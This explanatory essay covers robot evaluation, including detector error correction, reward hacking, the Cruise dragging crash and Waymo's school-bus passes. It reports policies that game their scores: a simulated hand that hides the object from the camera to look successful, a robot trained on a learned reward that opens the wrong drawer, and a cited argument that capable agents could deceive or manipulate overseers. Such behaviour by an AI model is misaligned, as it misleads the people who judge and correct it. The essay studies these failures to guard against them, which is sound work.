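Suppose a detector accepts 90% of real successes and rejects 64% of real failures. Its balanced accuracy is 0.77, the same as the best mean in FailBench. If a policy's true success rate is p, the rate that the detector reports is

observed rate = 0.90p + 0.36(1 − p)

because it also accepts 36% of the failures. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 68.4% of the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time appears to reach 63%. Both look better than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5.4.

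The detector's errors are more harmful when successes are rare, as they often are early in training. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time, the detector labels 41% of attempts as successes, and 78% of those are actually failures. An engineer who used it to select training examples would collect mostly failures.

If she knows the detector's recalls, she can undo the distortion in the average:

true rate = (observed rate + failure recall − 1) / (success recall + failure recall − 1)

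For the first policy, this gives (0.684 + 0.64 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.64 − 1) = 0.324 / 0.54 = 0.60. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula doesn't identify which attempts the detector got wrong, and it magnifies random error because it divides by 0.54. At these rates, she needs about three times as many attempts as with perfect labels to get the same precision, even if she knows both recalls exactly. If the detector is no better than chance, the denominator is zero and the formula can't be used.

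The formula also assumes that the recalls are right for the policy being measured. Suppose the second policy tends to leave pegs almost seated, so the detector rejects only 40% of its failures. The observed rate is then 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 75%, which is higher than the better policy's 68.4%. If the engineer applies the correction with the old failure recall of 64%, she gets 72% for the worse policy and 60% for the better one, which makes the false lead larger. Even a fall in failure recall from 64% to about 53% would make the two policies look equal.

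Differences of this size are plausible, since Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the sources in FailBench. Those sources differ in robot, camera and task as well as in policy, so the range doesn't show how much recall varies between policies on one task. But it does suggest that engineers shouldn't use recall figures from a published benchmark for their own systems.

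### Training against a partial view

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. One simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. People who judged depth from a single flat view chose these clips, and training reinforced the behaviour. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

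*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which reinforcement learning from human feedback goes wrong. In this method, people compare pairs of rollouts, a model learns from their choices which rollouts are better, and a policy learns to score well under that model. The paper's examples are software assistants that can hide error messages, but the mathematics also applies to a robot.

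They distinguish a rollout's true return, G, from its apparent return, G_obs, which is the return that evaluators would expect after seeing only the observations. Evaluators overestimate a rollout by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimate it by max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues then define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the best true return:

- Deceptive inflation means that evaluators overestimate the policy more on average than they overestimate the reference policy, and that its average apparent return is higher.
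- Overjustification means that evaluators underestimate the policy less on average, but its average true return is lower. The policy has given up real performance to make a better impression.

Suppose a robot hand can grasp an object in two ways, and a successful grasp is worth 1. An open grasp succeeds 60% of the time and leaves the object in full view. A covered grasp succeeds 30% of the time and blocks the view, but when the view is blocked, evaluators think there is an 80% chance that the hand is holding the object.

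| Grasp | Average true return | Average apparent return | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Covered | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The last figure is 0.56 because 70% of covered grasps fail and evaluators credit each failure with 0.8. Training on their choices favours the covered grasp, a result called deceptive inflation. Overjustification would occur if the covered grasp succeeded 90% of the time but suspicious evaluators credited it with only 0.2. Training would then favour the open grasp, which evaluators judge accurately but which succeeds less often.

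Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for apparent return but not for true return, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is optimal for true return but not for apparent return. The proof assumes that the state fully determines the observations. It also assumes that evaluators choose between rollouts by the returns they expect, with a particular pattern of random error, and that the training method has unlimited comparisons but treats the evaluators as if they had seen everything. The theorem doesn't show how often real training produces such a policy.

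A policy is "deceptive" here if it leads the evaluators to false beliefs, whether or not it intends to. If the evaluators knew that covered grasps succeed 30% of the time, they would credit them with 0.3, and the incentive would disappear. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training method information about what evaluators could see and what they believed. This produced the best policy in three of four small experiments, whereas ordinary training failed in all four. But evaluators' beliefs are difficult to know in practice, and sometimes even complete knowledge of them isn't enough to determine the true return.

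Replacing the evaluators with a vision-language model would probably create the same incentive. If engineers train a policy on a detector's verdicts, the policy can improve its score by succeeding more often or by failing in ways that the detector labels as success. The detector's failure recall may therefore be lower after training than the engineers measured beforehand, and in that case the correction formula gives misleading results.

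### The Cruise collision

A robot may also choose its next action based on its own assessment of an outcome. On 2 October 2023, software in a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco misclassified a collision, and the car then dragged a woman along the road.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company submitted to NHTSA, and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent both confirm this. Cruise (2024) filed the Exponent analysis with California's utilities commission, together with a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Neither document is fully independent of Cruise, but both describe the same central error, which the company had little reason to invent.

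A human-driven Nissan struck a woman at a crossing and threw her into a robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped 1.8 seconds later. It then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

Cruise had designed the software to choose a response based partly on where an impact occurred. The car was supposed to stay where it was after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after many others. The software wrongly classified this impact as a side collision and started to pull over. Exponent's analysis traced the error to an inaccurate estimate of the woman's position. A mislabelled lane edge in the car's map also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map error led the software to treat the spot as unacceptable.

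A camera on the car's left side recorded the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them, and it never recognized that a person was under the car. About 3.8 seconds after the impact, the traction control system reacted because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, a mismatch between the left rear wheel and the others triggered an immediate stop, and the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

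Unlike the two identical peg images, the recordings of the collision contained enough information to distinguish a woman under the car from a side collision, so a better detector could in principle have made the right choice. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise told NHTSA that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

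Cruise's staff also drew a wrong conclusion from a partial record. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the first video they received lasted 14 seconds and ended before the dragging. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, and nothing in the clip contradicted this. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer recognized the dragging from other technical data. The full 45-second video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but staff received no notification of it until 6:28 a.m.

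Some people seem to have known about the dragging sooner. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), an analysis based on the published reports, says the remote assistance team seemed to know almost at once. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the two operators whose accounts appear in Cruise's notes, so the timing is uncertain.

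### Better evidence

If images don't reveal that a peg has jammed, a force sensor in the robot's wrist may detect that it stuck before reaching the bottom of the hole. A touch sensor can show whether the gripper has closed on nothing. Adding a sensor can't lower the highest balanced accuracy a detector could achieve, since the detector could work without using the sensor's data, but it doesn't necessarily raise it. In Bedi's simulation, adding force data made no measurable difference. Four of the sources in FailBench contain force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the detectors only images, so it is unknown whether contact data would have helped with assembly. A touch sensor in the gripper also can't detect what happens to an object after the gripper lets go.

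More cameras help when one angle hides the decisive detail, provided the detector can combine the views. In one FailBench attempt, the grapes appear to be in the gripper in one camera's view, but two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and incorrectly labeled the attempt a "success". Extra cameras don't help when the detail is at the bottom of a closed hole, because no camera outside the socket can show it.

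Human audit works even when the detector's recalls differ between policies, because an engineer can audit each policy separately. For the policy whose true success rate is 50% and whose observed rate is 75%, she randomly draws 150 attempts that the detector accepted and 50 that it rejected, and a person checks them. On average, 90 of the 150 and 10 of the 50 are real successes. These counts give an estimate of 0.75 × 90/150 + 0.25 × 10/50 = 50%, which is correct, and she doesn't need to know the detector's recalls to calculate it.

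But the detector has saved her very little work. Her estimate has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, compared with about 7 if she had ignored the detector and had a person check 200 random attempts. The audit also assumes that the auditor can tell whether an attempt succeeded. If the auditor only watches the recordings, attempts like those in the 65 unclear videos will remain unclear, and a jammed peg that the detector marks as seated will look seated to the auditor too.

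Someone may therefore have to examine the object itself after the attempt. A technician can measure the depth of a peg with a gauge or switch on an assembled device. After a vehicle crash, someone can likewise find out what happened before the vehicle moves again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by waiting for remote confirmation after the crash. The remote operator would still depend on the car's cameras, and a stationary car may block traffic or an ambulance. In a laboratory, inspection takes time that could be used for further attempts, so engineers will usually inspect only a sample. They also have to avoid altering the result, since a technician who presses on a jammed peg to check it may push it into place.

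## Scores that leave out part of what matters

Even when a technician has measured every peg's final position with a gauge and nobody doubts the results, the engineer has to turn them into a score to compare policies, and that score may omit things she cares about. If each seated peg earns 1 point, the total is the same whether or not the arm dented the socket while inserting the peg.

Engineers call the score they compute a proxy reward because it stands in for what they want. The true reward is the score they would compute if they could write down everything that matters. Nobody has a true reward for a real kitchen or street, but imagining one lets engineers ask when a policy can be worse despite a higher proxy score.

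### Hackable scores

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

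Moving from policy π to policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Suppose the proxy for the cup task gives 1 point for each standing cup, while the true reward also subtracts half a point for each scratched shelf.

| Policy | Cups that stand | Shelves scratched | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Fast | 90% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

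An engineer who sees only the proxy will pick the fast policy, which is the worse one.

A score that leaves something out doesn't always rank a worse outcome above a better one. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy score gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen, a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen.

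The safe version is safe only if the robot either always cleans a room or never cleans it. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy returns are 1 and 0.9, but the true returns are 1 and 1.9, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. By randomizing, a policy can trade a little of one thing for a little of another at almost any rate, so two rewards that value any such trade differently will rank some pair of policies differently. This remains true when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

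The result is less alarming for an engineer with a short list of finished policies. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, some proxy differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking, though the engineer still has to find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because one reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never come across that pair. They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. That validation needs evidence other than the score, or it will leave out the same things.

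### Training on the score

Some scores are incomplete even though no one has trained a policy to exploit the gap. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (Kshirsagar and Rypkema, 2026), a workshop paper from November, identifies an example in a public benchmark. A simulated arm has 15 seconds to pick up a box and place it in a circle on a table. The benchmark checks where the box is but not whether the arm put it there. In 5 of the 200 scenarios, the box starts directly above the circle, and the benchmark registers success at about 0.3 seconds, before the policy has meaningfully acted. A policy that does nothing therefore scores 2.5%.

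The effect is large for weak policies. One policy had 10 recorded successes in 200 attempts, but 5 were artefacts, and its success rate fell from 5% to 2.6% once the researchers removed those scenarios. Six other evaluations recorded a 2.5% success rate with no real successes. A policy that succeeded in 80% of the remaining scenarios would have a recorded rate of 80.5%, barely higher. Kshirsagar and Rypkema exclude any completion in under a second and watch the recording of every claimed success. Running a policy that does nothing is another easy way to find such scenarios.

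Their policies learned by copying demonstrations, so training didn't reward them for exploiting the flaw. The error came from the same five scenarios in every evaluation, so it was easy to subtract. A policy trained to maximize this score might learn to knock the box into the circle from across the table, if that were easier than picking it up, and removing five scenarios wouldn't correct for that.

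A high score is weaker evidence that a policy is good when engineers have trained the policy on that score. Suppose that, among policies trained some other way, 90% of good ones and 10% of bad ones get a high score. An engineer who was 50% confident that a policy was good would become 90% confident after seeing a high score. Now suppose the policies were trained on the score, and 95% of good ones and 80% of bad ones get a high score, because training can raise a policy's score without improving what the score omits. The same result would raise her confidence from 50% to only 54%.

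*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this distinction into a definition of reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It is hackable if the policy with the highest proxy return earns a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

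*Correlated Proxies* uses traffic as an example. Higher average speeds normally go with shorter commutes, but optimizing for average speed can break that correlation. If nine cars travel at 60 mph while a tenth waits indefinitely to join the road, the average is 54 mph, which is higher than if all ten traveled at 50 mph, even though the tenth commuter never gets to work. In the paper's experiment, a policy trained to maximize average speed did worse on commute time than typical human driving.

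### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, an October preprint, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot policy trains on a learned reward model. The reward model, Robometer, uses eight camera frames and an instruction to estimate the probability that the robot has succeeded. The robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The images showed which drawer had moved, so the sensors weren't at fault.

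Luo and colleagues started from a policy that had never trained on a learned reward. They trained some copies on Robometer's score and others on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They ran the resulting policies in simulation and on a real arm, with 120 physical attempts per row of the table. An attempt counts as "wrong drawer" if the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one.

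| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Training on Robometer made the robot better at the task but much more likely to open the wrong drawer. On the real arm, the trained robot opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The two trained policies' wrong-drawer rates differ by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

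Two common checks would have missed this. Engineers often check that a reward model separates successes from failures, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was high because the robot achieved very little in most failures, and those are easy to score. The success rate also rose during training, which is the other common check.

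The explanation lies in how the training works. It raises the score while penalizing departures from the starting policy, and in the ideal case each attempt's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(score/β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimization. In the starting policy, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer failures would rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. This is roughly what happened. Wrong-drawer attempts didn't need to outscore successes in order to multiply, because they only had to outscore the average attempt.

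Whether the training improved the robot depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. Successes rose by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, so the robot became worse if the harm from opening the wrong drawer is more than about 94% of the benefit from opening the right one. The harm is probably small for a kitchen drawer, but it could be much larger if the robot were fetching medicines. The same training run could therefore count as reward hacking in a pharmacy but not in a kitchen, under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

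Luo and colleagues offer a check that engineers can run before training. The engineers run the starting policy, label its wrong-object attempts, and flag the reward model if those attempts score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. The check's prediction was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, and seven of the predictions were made in advance. But the studies cover only two simulated tasks, and the check works only for a kind of failure that somebody has already thought of.

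They also repaired the reward. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only about 2 points, and success rose as much as it did with the simulator's record. The repair removes the reward for moving other objects but adds no penalty for it. A robot that knocks over a vase on the way to the drawer would lose no reward, because the vase is upright again in the images that Robometer scores.

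### Reward functions for driving

Researchers have mostly written the reward functions for autonomous driving by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

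Designers can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 points for a collision. Crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, which is more than the 0 points it earns by staying parked.

Raising the penalty to 50 points fixes that comparison, but the reward still tolerates a lot of risk. A car that has one collision every 50 kilometres would earn 50 points between collisions and lose 50 in each, so on average it does as well as a parked car. Under this simple reward, the break-even distance between collisions, in kilometres, equals the penalty in points. Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even distance for the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still do as well as a parked car, according to their rough estimate of how often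 such drivers crash.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to one of the nine, which came from a racing video game. Light penalties also have a practical use, because a policy that still drives badly may learn not to move if collisions are penalized too heavily. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level as the policy improves, while keeping a separate record of the true reward. In practice, all eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved acceptably. The papers were academic and industrial research from before mid-2021, so they don't show how companies train the cars now on the road.

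A driving score has to cover more than avoiding collisions. Knox and colleagues also list progress, time, fuel, vehicle wear, the passenger's experience, effects on people outside the vehicle, and obeying the law. Many measures used by companies and regulators, such as miles per collision, cover only distance and a count of one kind of bad event. A car can do well on such a measure while repeatedly breaking traffic law.

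### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a driverless Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, 2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

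*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars. In one Austin incident, The Straits Times reported, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) includes the company's chronology, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo reported no collisions in the filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said there were no collisions in the Austin incidents either, in a statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis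 for improperly passing school buses*. He also said he was confident that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin.

A score that counts only collisions gives all 23 passes full marks. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of how dangerous the passes were. If they were independent and equally risky, 23 passes without a collision would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a collision risk of up to 12% per pass. The real risk is surely far lower, but people know this from general experience of traffic, not from these 23 events. The comparison with human drivers requires the number of stopped buses that each group met, and the passes would be unlawful even if that comparison were favourable.

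The incident of 12 January 2026 is harder to judge. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) places it at about 7:55 a.m. in Austin, while students were boarding. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Other vehicles then passed the bus, which, according to CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, prompted the car to send a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no. The car then drove past the extended arms, and nobody was hurt.

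This would count as a success on several plausible scores. The car avoided a collision, lost little time and acted on the answer it received. It also behaved like the traffic around it, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. The stop was correct and so, arguably, was the decision to ask. But the assistant's answer was wrong, and passing the bus broke Texas law whoever was to blame. An engineer assessing only the car's software might say that it chose reasonably given the answer, while one assessing the whole system, including the assistant, would say that the system failed.

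On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA will use the query, which is not itself a finding, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

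The agency's statement and Waymo's reply could both be true, because they count different things over different periods. For example, if NHTSA had counted incidents over 12 school weeks before the fix and 36 after it, 60% would have come after the fix even if it had halved the weekly rate. A majority after the fix therefore shows that the problem continued, but not that the fix did nothing. Outsiders can't work out the actual rate because the public notice hides the total, according to the headline of Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

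Waymo's citation count can also leave out illegal passes, because a car is cited only if a camera records the violation or an officer sees it, and the authorities then act. Schools are closed for much of the summer, when there are fewer school buses to pass. Eight months without a citation is encouraging but indirect evidence that no car made an illegal pass in that time.

### Rewards from the environment

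One response to bad scores is to rely less on human judgement and more on measured consequences. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to training in which people rate an agent's proposals before seeing the results. An agent trained that way can't discover a better method if the raters fail to recognize it. They want rewards grounded in the environment, such as energy use, exam results or a person's heart rate. Human reports can also count as grounded if they describe a consequence, such as when someone eats a cake and says whether it was good.

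The drawer experiment gives this view some support. The simulator's measurement of the middle drawer was a grounded reward in roughly their sense, and policies trained on it learned the task without a clear rise in wrong-drawer failures. Robometer's scores, which were based on the pictures, were a poorer guide.

But somebody had chosen to measure the middle drawer, and the measurement left out the upper one. From the same starting policy, training on that measurement raised by about 5 points the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer, counting those in which it also completed the task. This is weak evidence, because the margin of error was almost as large and a similar comparison from a different starting policy found no rise. The objection that a score can leave out something important doesn't depend on this result. Collisions are about as grounded as a signal can be,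 but they were the wrong thing to count in the school bus case. Knox and colleagues also note that a car's passengers, its manufacturer, nearby pedestrians and the government may each want different things from it. Measuring more accurately doesn't settle how much weight each should get.

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this problem. They propose that a neural network choose and combine grounded signals according to what a user asks for. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's later feedback would adjust the combination. If the agent began to cause harm, people would show concern and the reward would change before the harm became severe. They accept that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

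Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply that this leaves the central problem unsolved, because a sufficiently capable agent could do better under such a reward by deceiving or manipulating the people whose feedback is supposed to correct it (*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2025). No robot in this section did so, and a more ordinary difficulty with present robots is that people can only object to what they notice.

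In Austin they did notice, because cameras on the buses recorded the passes. The school district complained, and Waymo changed its software even though no collision had prompted it to. This is the kind of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind, but it was slow. Waymo cars were still passing stopped buses two months after the fix. The correction also depended on cameras that were there to catch human drivers.

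## Consequences that arrive after scoring

A cup that overhangs the shelf may fall hours after the engineer has recorded a success, and her data won't show the fall. To find out whether it fell, she has to record for longer or predict what happened after the recording ended.

If the recording does include the cup's fall, she has to work out which of the several hundred actions the arm took beforehand was the mistake. Recording for longer doesn't help her find it.

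### Early measurements in place of late ones

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure something earlier, called a surrogate outcome. A treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, heart attack survivors took drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. More than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

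The biostatistician Ross Prentice set out the condition that a surrogate has to meet in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Let S be the early measurement, Y the late outcome and π the policy that acted. The central requirement is

P(Y | S, π) = P(Y | S)

Once the engineer knows S, knowing which policy placed the cup should not help her predict Y any better. It isn't enough for S to predict Y well in the data she already has.

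Suppose S records whether the cup is standing when the gripper opens, and Y records whether it is still standing the next morning. A standing cup stays up overnight 99% of the time if it rests fully on the shelf and 59% of the time if it overhangs. The engineer has overnight data only for an old policy. That policy left 10% of its standing cups overhanging, so 95% of all its standing cups stayed up overnight. She uses that 95% to predict how two new policies will do.

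| Policy | Standing at release | Share of those overhanging | Predicted standing next morning | Actually standing next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 10% | 76% | 76% |
| Fast | 90% | 50% | 86% | 71% |

Using the early measurement alone, the engineer would pick the wrong policy. Prentice's condition fails because the fast policy affects the cup's survival in a way that S doesn't capture. If she also measures the overhang, the condition holds in this example, and she predicts 71% for the fast policy.

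Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed this remedy in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome, then compare treatments on that prediction. In data from a Californian job-training experiment, employment over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. Their method also requires the link between early and late outcomes to be the same in the old and new data. A new cup with a narrower base could change that link even if the engineer measured every overhang.

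She can test the condition by leaving a random sample of each policy's cups overnight. If cups with the same early measurements fall more often under one policy, she has left something out of those measurements. Without this follow-up, she may depend on records someone else keeps, like the bus-camera footage in Waymo's school-bus recall.

Wear is harder to handle because it affects later attempts. Suppose a policy grips harder than it needs to, and the gripper pads wear smooth after 2,000 attempts instead of 10,000. A video of any single attempt might look normal. If the engineer is testing another policy by the time cups start to slip, the failures count against the wrong policy. Alternating the two policies would only split the failures between them. Measuring the thickness of the pads would be a better way to catch the wear early than watching video.

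### Attempts that run out of time

A recording can also end before the robot succeeds. Researchers usually stop an attempt after a fixed time and record a failure if the robot hasn't finished. Suppose a policy finishes 60% of its attempts within the limit, would finish another 25% with an extra minute, and would never finish the rest. Its recorded success rate is 60%, although it would eventually succeed 85% of the time.

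Truncation bias is the error of treating unfinished attempts as if they could never succeed. It is an error only if the time limit exists for the laboratory's convenience. If somebody needs the robot to put a cup on the shelf within a minute, an attempt that takes longer has failed.

The bias is probably worst for policies that recover from their mistakes, because recovering takes time. It can also affect methods that learn values from logged data, such as fitted Q-evaluation, if they treat a time-out as the end of the task. An engineer could use a learned video model to generate the missing minutes, but errors grow as the video gets longer.

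*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that needs only the recorded attempts and their success labels. The correction is based on liveness, an idea from control theory about whether a system ever reaches a desired set of states.

Each recorded state s gets a number l(s), which is −1 if the task is complete in that state and 1 if it isn't. An attempt's score is the lowest l(s) it reaches, so one completed state is enough for a score of −1. The value of a state is the average score of the attempts that continue from it, so lower values are better. If 90% of those attempts succeed, the value is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8.

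This value doesn't distinguish an arm that is about to finish from one that has barely started, so Wang and colleagues add a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ min{l(s), V(s′)}

Here s′ is the next recorded state, and min takes the smaller of the two numbers. For a state k steps before completion, the formula gives

V = 1 − 2γᵏ

With γ = 0.993, the setting for the simulated tasks, the value is about 0.51 when 200 steps remain, 0.01 when 100 remain, −0.41 when 50 remain, and −1 at completion. In an attempt that timed out, every state would have the value 1, as if success were infinitely far away.

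The correction takes two passes. The first covers only the successful attempts and gives each state a value based on how many steps remained. The second covers all attempts and uses those values in place of l(s). Suppose an attempt timed out while the arm was holding the cup above the shelf, and a successful attempt passed through the same position 40 steps before completion. That state now gets a value of about −0.5 instead of 1, and the formula carries the improvement back to earlier states. An attempt that never overlaps with a successful one keeps the value 1 throughout.

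In practice, no two states are identical, so the method relies on a neural network that gives similar values to similar images. Its main weakness is that a hopeless state can look like a promising one and therefore get a similar value.

### Testing the correction

Wang and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In simulation, one policy put a bowl on a plate and another fitted a square nut over a peg. On a real arm, a person folded a cloth by remote control. The researchers trained on 200 attempts for each simulated task and 150 for the cloth, and half the attempts in each set had timed out.

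Each value corresponds to a number of steps, so the researchers could check the predictions against the recordings. In the final stretch of a successful attempt, a prediction counted as right if the predicted number of steps to success was no more than the length of that stretch. In a timed-out attempt, it counted as right if the predicted number was greater than a standard task length, which was 200 steps for the bowl task and 100 for the others. Each cell of the table gives the share of right predictions in successful attempts, then in timed-out ones. The Monte Carlo method trains a network to predict the return that followed each recorded moment.

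| Method | Bowl | Nut | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness, both passes | 98% / 92% | 73% / 89% | 64% / 92% |
| Liveness, no correction for time-outs | 84% / 98% | 63% / 92% | 30% / 97% |
| Monte Carlo | 67% / 97% | 52% / 92% | 24% / 95% |

The correction made predictions much better on successful attempts and slightly worse on timed-out ones. It helped most with the cloth, where the operator was unskilled and often had to try again. It helped less with the nut, because the policy had never learned to recover after dropping it.

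The figures for timed-out attempts are hard to interpret. For example, at step 200 of a bowl attempt that the researchers stopped at step 250, a prediction counts as right only if it puts success more than 200 steps away, but the recording shows only that the robot didn't finish in the next 50. The measure therefore partly rewards the pessimism that the correction is meant to remove. A more direct test would let the simulated attempts run past the limit and count how many succeed.

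The liveness formula also can't account for a success that is later reversed. Once a state has scored −1, nothing after it can change the minimum. If the cup stands at step 200 and topples at step 220, every earlier state keeps the value it would have had if the cup had stayed up. The method corrects for recordings that stop too early to include a success, but handling the overhanging cup would require a different definition of completion.

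### Which action to blame

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a post by a US robotics company, gives an example from making espresso. A robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle. The mistake shows up later, when the robot struggles to fit the portafilter into the machine. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a later success or failure is called temporal credit assignment.

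Even a small mistake can matter much later. Physical Intelligence describes a task in which a robot holds a screwdriver about 10 centimetres from the tip and has to place the tip on the screw with sub-millimetre precision. If the grasp is off by one degree, the tip is off by about 1.7 millimetres.

The crudest approach is to mark every action in a failed attempt as wrong and every action in a successful one as correct. This can work over enough attempts, since bad grasps turn up more often in failures. But it marks a good grasp as wrong whenever a later error makes the attempt fail.

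A learned value function, which predicts the expected return from each situation, does better. If the prediction drops just after the robot picks up the portafilter, the grasp was probably the mistake, whatever happens later.

### Learning from labelled attempts

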